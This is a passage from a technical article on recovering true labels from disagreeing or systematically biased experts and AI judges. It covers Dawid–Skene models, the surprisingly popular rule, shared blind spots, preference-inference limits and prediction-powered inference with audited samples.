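| 11 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |

We start with the majority's answers, under which 8 patients are ill and 12 are healthy, so $p = 0.4$. Judged against these answers, A found all 8 ill patients and raised one false alarm. B and C each found 5 of the 8 and raised no false alarms.

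Now take the patient whom only A called ill. The two explanations of these votes have the weights

$$\text{ill: } 0.4 \times 1 \times \tfrac{3}{8} \times \tfrac{3}{8} \approx 0.056, \qquad \text{healthy: } 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times 1 \times 1 = 0.050,$$

so the probability of illness is $0.056/(0.056+0.050)$, or about 0.53. The other 19 patients keep their first answers. A second round raises the 0.53 to 0.76, and further rounds take it towards 1.

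The algorithm has overruled the majority because B and C miss so many ill patients that their two "healthy" verdicts are weak evidence, while A rarely raises a false alarm. This could still be a mistake, since error rates of exactly zero from 20 patients are not believable, and A may have been wrong about this one. More patients would make the estimated error rates more reliable, but would not help if the experts' errors are not conditionally independent.

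The model also handles more than two possible answers, but then has many more unknowns. Dawid and Skene applied it to five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Each anaesthetist has 12 error rates, so there are 60 to estimate. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn that such estimates are likely to be very unstable except in very large samples.

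### Why three raters are enough

Walter and Irwig use a counting argument to explain how errors can be measured without knowing any true answers. $R$ raters can give $2^R$ combinations of yes and no. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so the data provide $2^R - 1$ independent numbers. The unknowns are the prevalence and two error rates per rater, or $2R+1$ in total.

| Raters | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
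|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Two raters are too few, and three are just enough. With four, six frequencies are left over to test whether the model fits.

Equal counts don't guarantee a solution, but here we can find one. Write $d_j = s_j - f_j$ for how well rater $j$ separates ill people from healthy ones. Under conditional independence, two raters' labels are correlated only because both depend on the truth, so their covariance is

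$$C_{ij} = p(1-p)\,d_i d_j .$$

With three raters, the unknown skills of raters 2 and 3 cancel in

$$\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}} = p(1-p)\,d_1^2 .$$

The prevalence comes from all three raters together. If $T$ is the average product of the three labels after subtracting each rater's mean, then

$$\frac{T^2}{C_{12}\,C_{13}\,C_{23}} = \frac{(1-2p)^2}{p(1-p)} .$$

The second equation gives $p$, the first then gives each $d_j$, and the error rates follow from how often each rater says yes.

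The equations have two solutions, because $p$ and $1-p$ fit equally well. The raters are mostly right in one solution and mostly wrong in the other, which swaps "ill" and "healthy". The analyst can't tell from the labels which solution is correct, and so has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

The solution also fails if one rater guesses at random, because that rater's $d_j$ is zero, which leads to division by zero. Ouyang and Xu (2021), in *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates*, describe such models as generically identifiable, meaning that the data determine the unknowns except in special cases like this one. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) extends the result to more categories, using Joseph Kruskal's theorem for three variables.

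Walter and Irwig applied the model to three radiologists who each checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining of the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and none saw it in 1,513.

| | Reader 1 misses | Reader 2 misses | Reader 3 misses | Men affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the majority as the truth | 15% | 25% | 16% | 4.5% |
| Hidden-truth model | 24% | 36% | 25% | 5.4% |

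The readers look better when scored against the majority vote than they do under the model, because each reader's own vote counts toward the majority. The model's estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points for the miss rates.

They also depend heavily on conditional independence. If the three readers miss cases independently, all three should miss about 2% of affected men ($0.24 \times 0.36 \times 0.25$), or about two of the 91. If some thickening is hard for any radiologist to see, all three could have missed many more among the 1,513, and nothing in the readings would reveal them.

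Walter and Irwig expect errors to be positively correlated in practice, because clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients. The model treats this agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it underestimates the error rates. It can also rate reader 2 as less accurate than readers 1 and 3 when those two may instead share errors that reader 2 doesn't make.

### Training the classifier at the same time

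The Dawid–Skene model ignores what is in the X-ray. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) replaces the single prevalence $p$ with a classifier's prediction for each case, based on the case description $X$. Each round of the algorithm also refits the classifier to the current probabilities of illness, then uses its predictions as evidence alongside the experts' labels. If the experts are split over an image that resembles many malignant ones, the estimate moves towards malignant.

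The method amounts to a weighted vote. Changing rater $j$'s label from no to yes adds

$$\log\frac{s_j}{1-s_j} + \log\frac{1-f_j}{f_j}$$

to the log-odds of illness. For a radiologist who finds 90% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of benign lesions, this is 5.1. For a novice with 57% and 62%, it is 0.8.

Raykar and colleagues tested the method on mammograms from 2,115 cases, 497 of them malignant, with diagnoses known from biopsies. They simulated two expert radiologists and three novices. A classifier trained with their method had an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.882 for one trained on majority votes and 0.915 for one trained on the biopsies. With one expert and seven novices, the AUCs were 0.906 for their method and 0.884 for majority votes. The simulation favoured the method because the researchers generated the radiologists' errors independently, an assumption built into the model.

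A second test used four real radiologists, who had read breast MRI scans of 75 lesions. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.828 when trained on majority votes and 0.909 when trained on biopsy results. This is encouraging, but only 28 of the lesions were malignant, and the method's estimates of the true labels were hardly better than the majority vote's (AUC 0.944 against 0.937).

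Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their main assumptions is quite true. They assume that radiologists make errors independently, but almost every radiologist spots an advanced cancer. They also assume that a radiologist's error rates are the same for every kind of case, but some radiologists are better at certain kinds of lesion. The second assumption matters most when experts have a blind spot. In the example of ten thousand patients, each expert recognises 90% of typical ill cases and 5% of those with the unusual pattern, but the model would give each expert a single rate of 73%.

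### Modelling each doctor separately

In *Who Said What* (2018), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues showed how much random error in its training labels a neural network can tolerate. They took 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and changed some of the labels to a random wrong digit. The network misread 1.01% of test images when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and only 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

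The wrong labels were scattered, like the false beliefs of Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, an image of a 3 had the label "3" 20% of the time and each of the other nine labels only about 9% of the time. The noise still made the labels less useful. Guan and colleagues needed only about 1,000 correct labels to match the result from the full set with 80% of its labels wrong.

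They then studied photographs of the retina, which doctors grade on a five-point scale for damage caused by diabetes. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 71% of the time. The training set had 126,522 images, each graded by one or more of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees.

The usual approach is to train a network to predict the doctors' average opinion. Guan and colleagues instead gave the network a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, and one more for all the others combined. For a new image, the network predicts what each doctor would say and averages the predictions. The researchers then learned how much weight to give each modelled doctor.

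| Method | Test images graded wrongly |
|---|---|
| Predict the average opinion | 23.83% |
| Predict each doctor, then average equally | 21.86% |
| Predict each doctor, then use learned weights | 20.58% |

By comparison, first cleaning the labels with a Dawid–Skene-type algorithm reduced the error by only 0.09 percentage points. Letting the weights vary from image to image didn't help.

The researchers learned each doctor's weight from the labels alone. For each training image, they adjusted the weights so that the models of doctors who had not graded the image predicted the grades of those who had. A doctor's weight therefore rises when their model helps predict colleagues' grades, but not when they see something that all the others miss. The test might not reveal that such observations were lost, because its reference grades also came from experts, three retinal specialists who discussed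 each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

### Experts who learned from the same teacher

*Max-MIG* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes three hospitals, each with one senior doctor. The seniors make independent mistakes, but juniors repeat the mistakes of the senior who trained them. If one hospital supplies 50 of the 60 raters, a majority vote mostly reflects the habits of that hospital's senior. An algorithm that assumes the raters make independent mistakes does no better, because it counts the 50 similar opinions as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

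Cao and colleagues measured how much copying between experts reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With five independent simulated experts, a neural-network version of Raykar's method trained a classifier that was 86% accurate. They then added five junior experts, two of whom copied one of the original five while three copied another. The juniors' labels added no information and removed none, but accuracy with Raykar's method fell to 64%. With their own method, it stayed at about 86%.

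One method trains two models together. The first predicts the answer from the image, and the second predicts it from the experts' labels. Training rewards them for agreeing about the same image and penalises them for agreeing across different images, which stops them from giving the same answer for every image. The idea is that images and labels have only the truth in common, so the models can agree only by predicting the true answer.

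This allows juniors to copy seniors, but it needs a different assumption, that the experts' labels are unrelated to the image once the truth is fixed. The simulated experts met this assumption because their errors depended only on the true class. A blind spot violates it, as when cardiologists miss blocked arteries because the ECG shows no ST elevation. The ECG then predicts their mistake, and the two models could agree by both learning it.

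Medical statisticians have tried to model correlated errors directly. In the latent trait model, each patient has a hidden score $\gamma$, which might reflect how conspicuous the disease is. Rater $j$ recognises an ill patient with probability

$$\Phi(a_j + b_j\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $a_j$ reflects the rater's general sensitivity and $b_j$ measures how much the score matters to that rater. A patient with a low score is hard for everyone whose $b_j$ is positive, so these raters tend to miss the same people. The multivariate probit model is more flexible. It gives every pair of raters its own correlation, one among ill patients and another among healthy ones.

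*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compared the latent trait and multivariate probit models on simulated data with five patterns of correlation. The model that assumes independence did badly for most patterns in which errors were correlated. The latent trait model, which researchers have used more often than the multivariate probit, did acceptably on data generated from its own assumptions. It failed when the correlations varied a lot between pairs of tests, and sometimes did worse than the model that assumes independence. The multivariate probit model did best overall.

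However, the flexible model has many more unknowns, because with $R$ raters it adds $R(R-1)$ correlations to the $2R+1$ unknowns of the independent model. With four raters, there are 21 unknowns but only 15 free frequencies. The two numbers are equal only with five raters, at 31 each. Cerullo and colleagues therefore combine the data with prior assumptions about how strong the correlations are likely to be. This is reasonable, but with few raters or few patients, the estimated error rates will partly reflect those assumptions.

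### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives a way to recover the truth when most people are wrong for the same reason. For example, most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because they know it is a large, historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because both groups are about equally confident.

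Those who say yes think almost everyone will agree with them, while those who know about Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Prelec and colleagues therefore ask each person for an answer and a forecast of how the others will vote. They choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose 65% of people say yes, but on average they predicted that 75% would. The rule picks "no" because it got 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%.

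To see why this works, imagine that everyone knows how the vote would go in each of two possible worlds. If the true answer were yes, 85% would say yes. If it were no, 65% would. Someone who gives "yes" a probability $q$ of being true will forecast

$$0.65 + 0.20\,q .$$

Every forecast of the "yes" vote lies between 65% and 85%. If the true answer is no, the actual "yes" vote is 65%, so the average forecast is too high. If the true answer is yes, the actual "yes" vote is 85%, so the average forecast is too low. Either way, the true answer gets a larger share of the vote than forecast. The average forecast is exactly 75% if common knowledge makes "yes" 53% likely before anyone considers their own evidence. Those who vote yes then forecast about 77%, and those who vote no forecast about 72%.

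Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule gives the right answer to any yes-or-no question when people reason in this ideal way, the sample is very large, and not everyone votes for the right answer. They also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always succeed, by constructing two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers. The rule assumes that people's private evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, but it can discount what they all know, because that shared knowledge shows up in their forecasts.

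They tested the rule in seven studies with 490 yes-or-no items in all, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on questions about state capitals but only 14% fewer on general-knowledge questions, partly because people mostly forecast votes close to an even split on the latter, which left little room to overturn the majority.

In the study closest to medicine, 25 dermatologists judged from photographs whether 80 biopsied skin lesions were malignant. The surprisingly popular answer agreed with the biopsies better than the majority answer did, and it also agreed better with the truth in every other study. A single study of this size is weak evidence, though, because in simulations with 50 questions and 30 ideal respondents, the rule's advantage was statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

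In the studies of art prices, the surprisingly popular rule corrected a bias that the experts shared. Gallery professionals looked at pictures of modern artworks and estimated their prices. For a work worth \$100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above \$30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, and the majority vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. Under the surprisingly popular rule, only about 25% of the votes was enough to call a work expensive, which removed the bias.

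When a question has more than two possible answers, several can get more votes than the experts predicted. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) constructs a case in which the answer that exceeds its predicted vote by the most is wrong. Prelec and colleagues give a more complex formula for these questions, but it requires further assumptions. The rule may also work less well when the raters are AI systems. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that it did worse than a majority vote at combining the answers of several language models, although a modified version usually did better than both.

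For a blind spot, the method mainly requires an informed minority. Suppose one cardiologist in ten can recognise a blocked artery without ST elevation and expects 10% of cardiologists to call it blocked, while the other nine expect 1%. The method then chooses "blocked" because 10% vote for it, more than the average forecast of about 2%. The hospital would have to ask for these forecasts, since ordinary medical records don't contain them.

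In the example of ten thousand patients, there is no such minority. Experts call 5% of people with the unusual pattern ill, whether or not those people are ill. An accurate forecast of the votes would therefore be 5% in both cases, and neither answer would be surprisingly popular. Asking experts about each other's votes can't reveal the truth if none of them sees it.

A minority can also be wrong in a way that others don't expect. If one cardiologist in ten mistook some harmless pattern for a sign of blockage, "blocked" would again get more votes than forecast, and the rule would choose it. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec accepts that minorities can be badly wrong, but argues that in most cases "the expert knows what the non-expert will think". When the rule overturns a majority, a hospital could check whether the minority was right by sending some of those patients for angiograms.

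## Errors that every expert shares

As the two-hospital example showed, the records can look the same whether the experts are right or wrong. Having more experts label each case doesn't change this. Setting out the argument in steps shows what would be enough to get around the problem.

### Two worlds with the same records

In the example of ten thousand patients, 300 people share an unusual pattern, and each expert calls 5% of them ill regardless of who is ill. Imagine two worlds that both fit this description. In the blind-spot world, 200 of the 300 are ill and the experts miss nearly all of them. In the healthy world, all 300 are healthy and the experts are right to dismiss them, apart from a few false alarms. Everyone else is the same in both worlds. The argument has four steps:

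1. A method receives only case descriptions and expert labels.
2. Both worlds produce these data with the same probabilities. For a person with the pattern, the chance that a particular $k$ of $R$ experts say "ill" and the rest say "healthy" is $0.05^k \times 0.95^{R-k}$ in either world.
3. A method's conclusions depend only on the data it receives, plus any random numbers it uses.
4. The method therefore reaches the same conclusions equally often in both worlds, and those conclusions are wrong in at least one of them.

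Flagging people with the pattern causes 100 errors in the blind-spot world and 300 in the healthy world. Not flagging them causes 200 errors in the blind-spot world and none in the healthy world. A method could instead assign everyone with the pattern a risk of one third, halfway between the true rates of two thirds and zero. The squared difference from the true rate would then be 0.11 in either world. But one third is below a cut-off of one half, so the method would still miss the 200 ill people in the blind-spot world.

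Step 3 is true of any algorithm, so we can avoid the conclusion only if step 1 or step 2 fails. Step 2 fails if we know something that rules out one of the worlds, and step 1 fails if we have data other than the labels. That data could include whatever a large language model learned before anyone showed it an expert's opinion.

### Assumptions that rule out one world

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that experts' errors are independent given the true label, which contradicts step 2. This assumption is false in the blind-spot world, where an expert misses 27% of all ill people but 70% of the ill people whom a colleague has missed. In the healthy world, the experts' errors are almost exactly independent, so the assumption favours that world whichever one is real.

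Assuming a limit on the size of the experts' errors has a similar effect. Suppose experts recognise at least half of the ill people of every kind. If they call only 5% of people with some pattern ill, at most 10% of those people can be ill, which rules out the blind-spot world. But nobody can justify this assumption without already knowing that there is no blind spot.

The problem has become pressing for AI developers, who often use panels of language models to judge other models' answers. All the judges may prefer long or well-formatted answers, so their agreement doesn't show that an answer is good. *CARE* (2026) models such shared influences as hidden variables alongside quality. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, point out that this approach still depends on assumptions about the structure of the scores, and they prove that the scores alone are not enough. In the simplest version of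 their model, the judges' scores for one answer form a list

$$x = u\,q + v\,c,$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality and $c$ is something irrelevant, such as its length. The lists $u$ and $v$ give each judge's sensitivity to quality and to length. If $q$ and $c$ are independent standard normal variables, the scores follow a normal distribution with covariance $uu^\top + vv^\top$. Swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves this unchanged, so even unlimited scores would not show whether a judge rewards quality or length.

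For simplicity, the theorem assumes that quality and length vary equally. If length varied more than quality, an analyst could use the scores to separate the two influences, but not to tell which one was quality.

More judges don't solve the problem either. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a leaderboard that ranks 20 equally good models by the average score of $k$ judges. One model comes top through luck and the judges' tastes, and its score overstates its quality by an average of

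$$1.87\sqrt{\rho\,\sigma_\beta^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{k}},$$

where $\sigma_\beta$ is the size of the judges' tastes, $\rho$ is the correlation between them and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the size of the random error. With $\sigma_\beta = 0.5$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon = 1$, a single judge overstates the winner by 2.09. Ten judges reduce this to 0.66 if their tastes are unrelated, but only to 1.07 if the correlation is 0.9. In that case no number of judges can reduce it below 0.89.

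Judges on real panels seem to share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine language models supply about as much evidence as two independent judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three sets of questions about what follows from a sentence or a story, and also found about two effective votes. They then measured how closely the panel's answers matched the spread of people's answers. By that standard, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people, and extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised this only to between 2.4 and 4.0.

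### Data that separate the worlds

We can detect that something is wrong if we also know what share of the population is ill. That share is 10% in the blind-spot world and 8% in the healthy world, so a reliable survey that found 10% would rule out the healthy world. However, the survey wouldn't show where to look for the 200 people the experts had missed.

Shin and Sala instead rewrite answers to change their length or formatting while trying to keep their quality the same, and have the same judges score both versions. In their model, subtracting one version's scores from the other's cancels quality and leaves $v$ times the change in length, plus noise. They can therefore estimate $v$ from these differences, which they could not do from the original scores. Their method then reduces the part of the scores that responds to the rewrites and combines the judges' scores in a way that is less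 sensitive to changes in length or formatting.

Shin and Sala tested the method on 12 datasets, with panels of 11 or 20 small open-weight models, and it did better than every other method on 11 of the datasets. On Yelp reviews, its average error was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for *CARE* and 1.02 for a majority vote. On Chatbot Arena, where the task is to predict which of two answers people preferred, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 60% for the better version of *CARE* and 52% for a majority vote. Shin and Sala didn't need true answers to make the rewrites, but they used a validation set to choose the kinds of rewrite and how strongly to correct the scores.

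This method can find only the biases that someone thinks to test. It also misses blind spots, where experts fail to react to something relevant, because it tests whether they react to something irrelevant. To find a blind spot, researchers have to change the truth and see whether the labels change. They can do this with code by adding a bug and checking whether reviewers notice, but they can't block a patient's artery to test whether doctors notice.

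*JABER* (2026) describes a system that, when judges agree, keeps open both the possibility that their label is right and the possibility that they share a bias. It updates how likely each is as new judgements arrive, and uses this to decide whether another check is worthwhile. This is a sensible way to allocate a budget for checks, but it requires at least one available check that is free of the shared bias.

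### Separating people's goals from their mistakes

The same problem arises when an AI system tries to infer what people want from what they do. Someone who keeps missing the train may want to catch it but misjudge the time, or may not care about catching it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot distinguish such explanations.

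They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it. The planner $p$ turns these wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer knows the person's complete policy $\pi$, meaning what they would do in every situation, and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

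An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- The person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always fails.

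Reversing both the goals and the planner in any realistic explanation produces another explanation that is about equally simple. An AI system that adopted the reversed explanation would work against everything the person wanted.

These results assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. The mirror image is a problem even if this conjecture is false.

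A preference for simple explanations would favour the hypothesis that the experts are always right, because it doesn't require describing a shared blind spot.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described the difficulty earlier. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and asked how to work out, even approximately, what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it leaves out all the practical obstacles, and considered it wide open. A more accurate model of someone's behaviour only imitates them better. To do better than the person, a system must separate their mistakes from the rest of their behaviour, and accurate prediction isn't enough to do that, whether the system is trained on a person's actions or on expert labels.

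Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about errors have worked for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

Learning a person's goals is harder than learning a diagnosis, because no instrument shows what someone wants the way an angiogram shows whether an artery is blocked. Asking people doesn't solve this, since their answers are also behaviour and may also be mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some such assumptions.

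### Scoring a model against the experts

The two worlds also make it hard for a developer to decide which of two models is better. Suppose one model flags all 300 people with the unusual pattern, and the other copies the experts' majority vote, which calls all 300 healthy. For simplicity, assume the majority is right about the other 9,700 people and both models agree with it there.

| | Agreement with the experts | True accuracy, blind-spot world | True accuracy, healthy world |
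|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all 300 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Copies the experts | 100% | 98% | 100% |

In the blind-spot world, ranking the models by their agreement with the experts puts them in the wrong order. A perfect model would score only 98% and rank below the copy. Agreement with the experts equals true accuracy only in the healthy world, so a developer who measures accuracy this way is assuming that there is no blind spot.

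For a yes-or-no question, let $a$ be the share of cases on which the model agrees with the reference, here the experts. Let $e$ be the share on which the reference is wrong, and $w$ the share on which both are wrong. Then

$$\text{true accuracy} = a + e - 2w .$$

For the copy in the blind-spot world, $a$ is 1 and both $e$ and $w$ are 0.02, which gives 0.98. For the model that flags all 300, $a$ is 0.97, $e$ is 0.02 and $w$ is 0, which gives 0.99. The data show $a$, and other studies may provide $e$, but $w$ depends on the hidden truth.

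A model scored against expert labels looks better than it is when it shares the experts' errors, and worse when its errors are unrelated to theirs. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive both effects for medical tests. For example, if their errors are unrelated, a model that is right 95% of the time agrees with a reference that is right 90% of the time on only 86% of cases, so the model can seem worse than the reference even though it is better.

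Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, works out how much we can learn without assuming anything about shared errors. In one example, the reference correctly identifies 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people, and it agrees with a new test 90% of the time. The new test's accuracy could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%, both for ill people and for healthy people. The formula gives the same range, since the new test might repeat all of the reference's errors ($w = 0.1$) or none of them ($w = 0$). In the upper half of the range, the new test is more accurate than the reference, but a study that treats the reference as perfect could never show this.

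Obradović narrows the range by assuming what he calls a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong about someone, the new test is at least as likely to repeat the error as to avoid it. In his example, this makes $w$ at least half of $e$ and lowers the upper limit from 100% to 90%. If the assumption holds only for ill people, the upper limit is 95%.

Obradović applies this to a widely used rapid test for COVID-19. The manufacturer had compared it with a laboratory PCR test, using swabs from the same place for both. If a swab picks up no virus, both tests are likely to miss the infection. In the final results, the rapid test missed 15.4% of the infections that PCR found. But if PCR finds only 90% of all infections, and the rapid test finds 84.6% of those and no others, then the rapid test finds only 76% of all infections and misses 24%. Obradović puts the true share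 of missed infections between 20% and 23.9%.

If the same experts label a model's training data and its test data, the model very plausibly tends to agree with them even when they are wrong. Such a model is probably no more accurate than its agreement score suggests. This tendency is much less plausible in a model trained on outcomes, whose true accuracy may be higher than its score. Agreement with experts is therefore not a fair way to compare the two kinds of model.

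These limits also require a figure for how often the reference is wrong. Obradović acknowledges that this seems circular, because measuring one reference would require another. He suggests that autopsies, biopsies or patients' responses to treatment can sometimes solve this problem. Without such checks, the estimate of $e$ will leave out errors that the whole profession shares.

### Correcting averages with a trusted sample

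The most dependable remedy is a trusted sample, a small set of cases whose true answers someone establishes at greater cost. Prediction-powered inference combines this sample with a much larger set of cheap labels. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula for estimating an average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{\text{unaudited}} \hat Y_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{\text{audited}} \big(Y_i - \hat Y_i\big).$$

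Here $\hat Y_i$ is the cheap label, $Y_i$ is the true answer, and $n_u$ and $n_\ell$ are the numbers of unaudited and audited cases. The first term is the estimate from the cheap labels alone, and the second corrects it using their average error in the audited cases.

In the blind-spot world, the experts' majority calls 8% of people ill. Among 1,000 randomly audited people, we would expect about 20 ill people whom the majority missed. Adding these two percentage points gives the correct rate of 10%. The same correction works on the models' scores. The copy falls from 100% to 98%, and the model that flags all 300 rises from 97% to 99%.

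The experts' labels make each audit more informative. Without them, each audit contributes a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ to the estimated illness rate. With them, the audits are needed only to estimate the share of the population who are ill but were missed by the majority. That share is 2%, so the variance is $0.02 \times 0.98 \approx 0.02$. Given enough unaudited cases, 1,000 audits are then about as informative as 4,600 would be without the labels. The labels have to be fairly good, however. When audits are a small fraction of all cases, the formula improves on the audits alone only if $\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y) < 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \hat Y)$. Poor labels make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

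Song and colleagues list three conditions:

- The audited cases must come from the same population as the rest, which random selection ensures.
- Whatever produces the cheap labels must not have learned from the audited cases, since it would then look more accurate on them than elsewhere.
- The information needed to produce a cheap label must be available for every case.

A test of the first two conditions used house prices predicted from satellite images. Reusing the training data for audits made the confidence intervals too narrow. When prices were missing for reasons related to the prices themselves, which is the problem of selective labels, every method was biased, including using only the measured prices.

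The trusted sample must also be free of the errors that the experts share. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to measure and correct the systematic errors of an AI judge. This removes the differences between the judge and the human annotators, but not the mistakes they have in common. To correct an error shared by a whole profession, the answers must come from a more reliable source, such as an angiogram, rather than from another opinion of the same kind.

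Prediction-powered inference also corrects an average, not individual labels. It could show that experts miss a fifth of ill people, but not which ones. Retraining a model requires a correction for each kind of case, so the sample must contain enough cases of each kind.

### Choosing which cases to audit

Random audits rarely include enough unusual cases. The pattern in the example occurs in 3% of people, so the chance that 100 audits miss it completely is $0.97^{100}$, or 4.8%. But on average the audits would include only three people with the pattern, two of them ill, and an auditor might attribute two missed patients to bad luck. If the pattern occurred in one person in a thousand, 100 audits would miss it 90% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including even one such person.

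Audits find more errors when they focus on cases where a model and the experts disagree. If a model trained on outcomes flags all 300 people with the pattern, 100 audits of those people would find about 67 expert mistakes, compared with about two in 100 random audits. This only works if the model doesn't make the same mistakes as the experts, and a model that has learned to copy them will make those mistakes too.

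Medical researchers have long used a version of this idea, called discrepant analysis, to measure the accuracy of new tests. They recheck only the patients on whom the new test and the reference disagree. Subtil and colleagues report that many statisticians and the US Food and Drug Administration reject the method as biased, usually in the new test's favour. The new test helps determine which patients are rechecked, and errors it shares with the reference are never corrected. In the blind-spot world, the copy of the experts always gives the same answers as they do, so nothing would be rechecked and it would keep its score of 100%. Subtil and colleagues nevertheless find the method preferable to the alternatives in some scenarios.

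Targeted audits are therefore a good way to find errors but can give misleading measures of accuracy. An auditor can correct for this by also checking some cases where the model and the experts agree, and weighting each audited case by the number of cases it represents. Suppose an auditor checks a random 50 of the 300 disagreements and a random 50 of the other 9,700 cases. Each audited disagreement represents six cases. About 33 of the 50 disagreements would reveal an expert's mistake, which gives the correct estimate of 200 mistakes in total. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops this approach for choosing cases strategically, and shows that it can give valid confidence intervals that are narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

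However, the weights can make the estimate unstable. Each audited agreement represents 194 cases, so a single mistake found in these audits would nearly double the estimate. Fifty random audits also have about a 60% chance of missing a second blind spot shared by the model and the experts if it affects 1% of cases.

### Correcting a panel of judges with a few hundred labels

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a small trusted sample can correct AI judges that share a bias. The method first uses many scores from AI judges to describe each model's skills, the skills each prompt requires and how much weight each judge gives each skill. It then keeps the descriptions of models and prompts fixed and uses a few human labels to learn how much weight people give the same skills.

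To test the method under a shared bias, they simulated panels of 20 judges. They varied how far the judges' weights differed from people's, from identical to exactly opposite, and how similar the judges were to each other, from near-copies to almost independent. They corrected each panel with either 100 or 400 human labels and repeated the experiment 48 times.

Diverse panels did as well as a reference panel of independent judges, however large the shared bias was. Even judges with exactly the wrong preferences were useful, because the method could learn from the human labels to reverse their scores. The method did poorly only when the judges were near-copies of each other and their weights were partly or wholly unrelated to people's. In the worst case, with 400 labels, the error was about twice that of the reference panel.

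Suppose people value both accuracy and clarity, while the judges reward accuracy and penalise clarity. If the weights differ from judge to judge, comparing their scores shows how accurate and how clear each answer is, and a few human labels can then show how much weight people give each quality. If all the judges use the same weights, their scores give only one combination of accuracy and clarity, and reweighting the judges can't separate the two.

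The simulation favoured the method, since it generated the scores from the same kind of model that the method fits, and it treated human labels as the truth. The judges also weighted the skills wrongly but didn't ignore any completely. In a blind spot, no expert's label depends on the illness, so there is nothing to reweight. A method would have to learn the missing sign from the case itself, using trusted answers for enough cases that show it.

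Panels of AI judges are easier to diversify than their effective vote counts might suggest. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and looked for better panels by replacing at most two of them. This raised their measure of diversity by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. The removed judges ranked in the top six for individual accuracy and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, but the stronger judges had mostly given the same answers as each other.

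## What a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's mistakes

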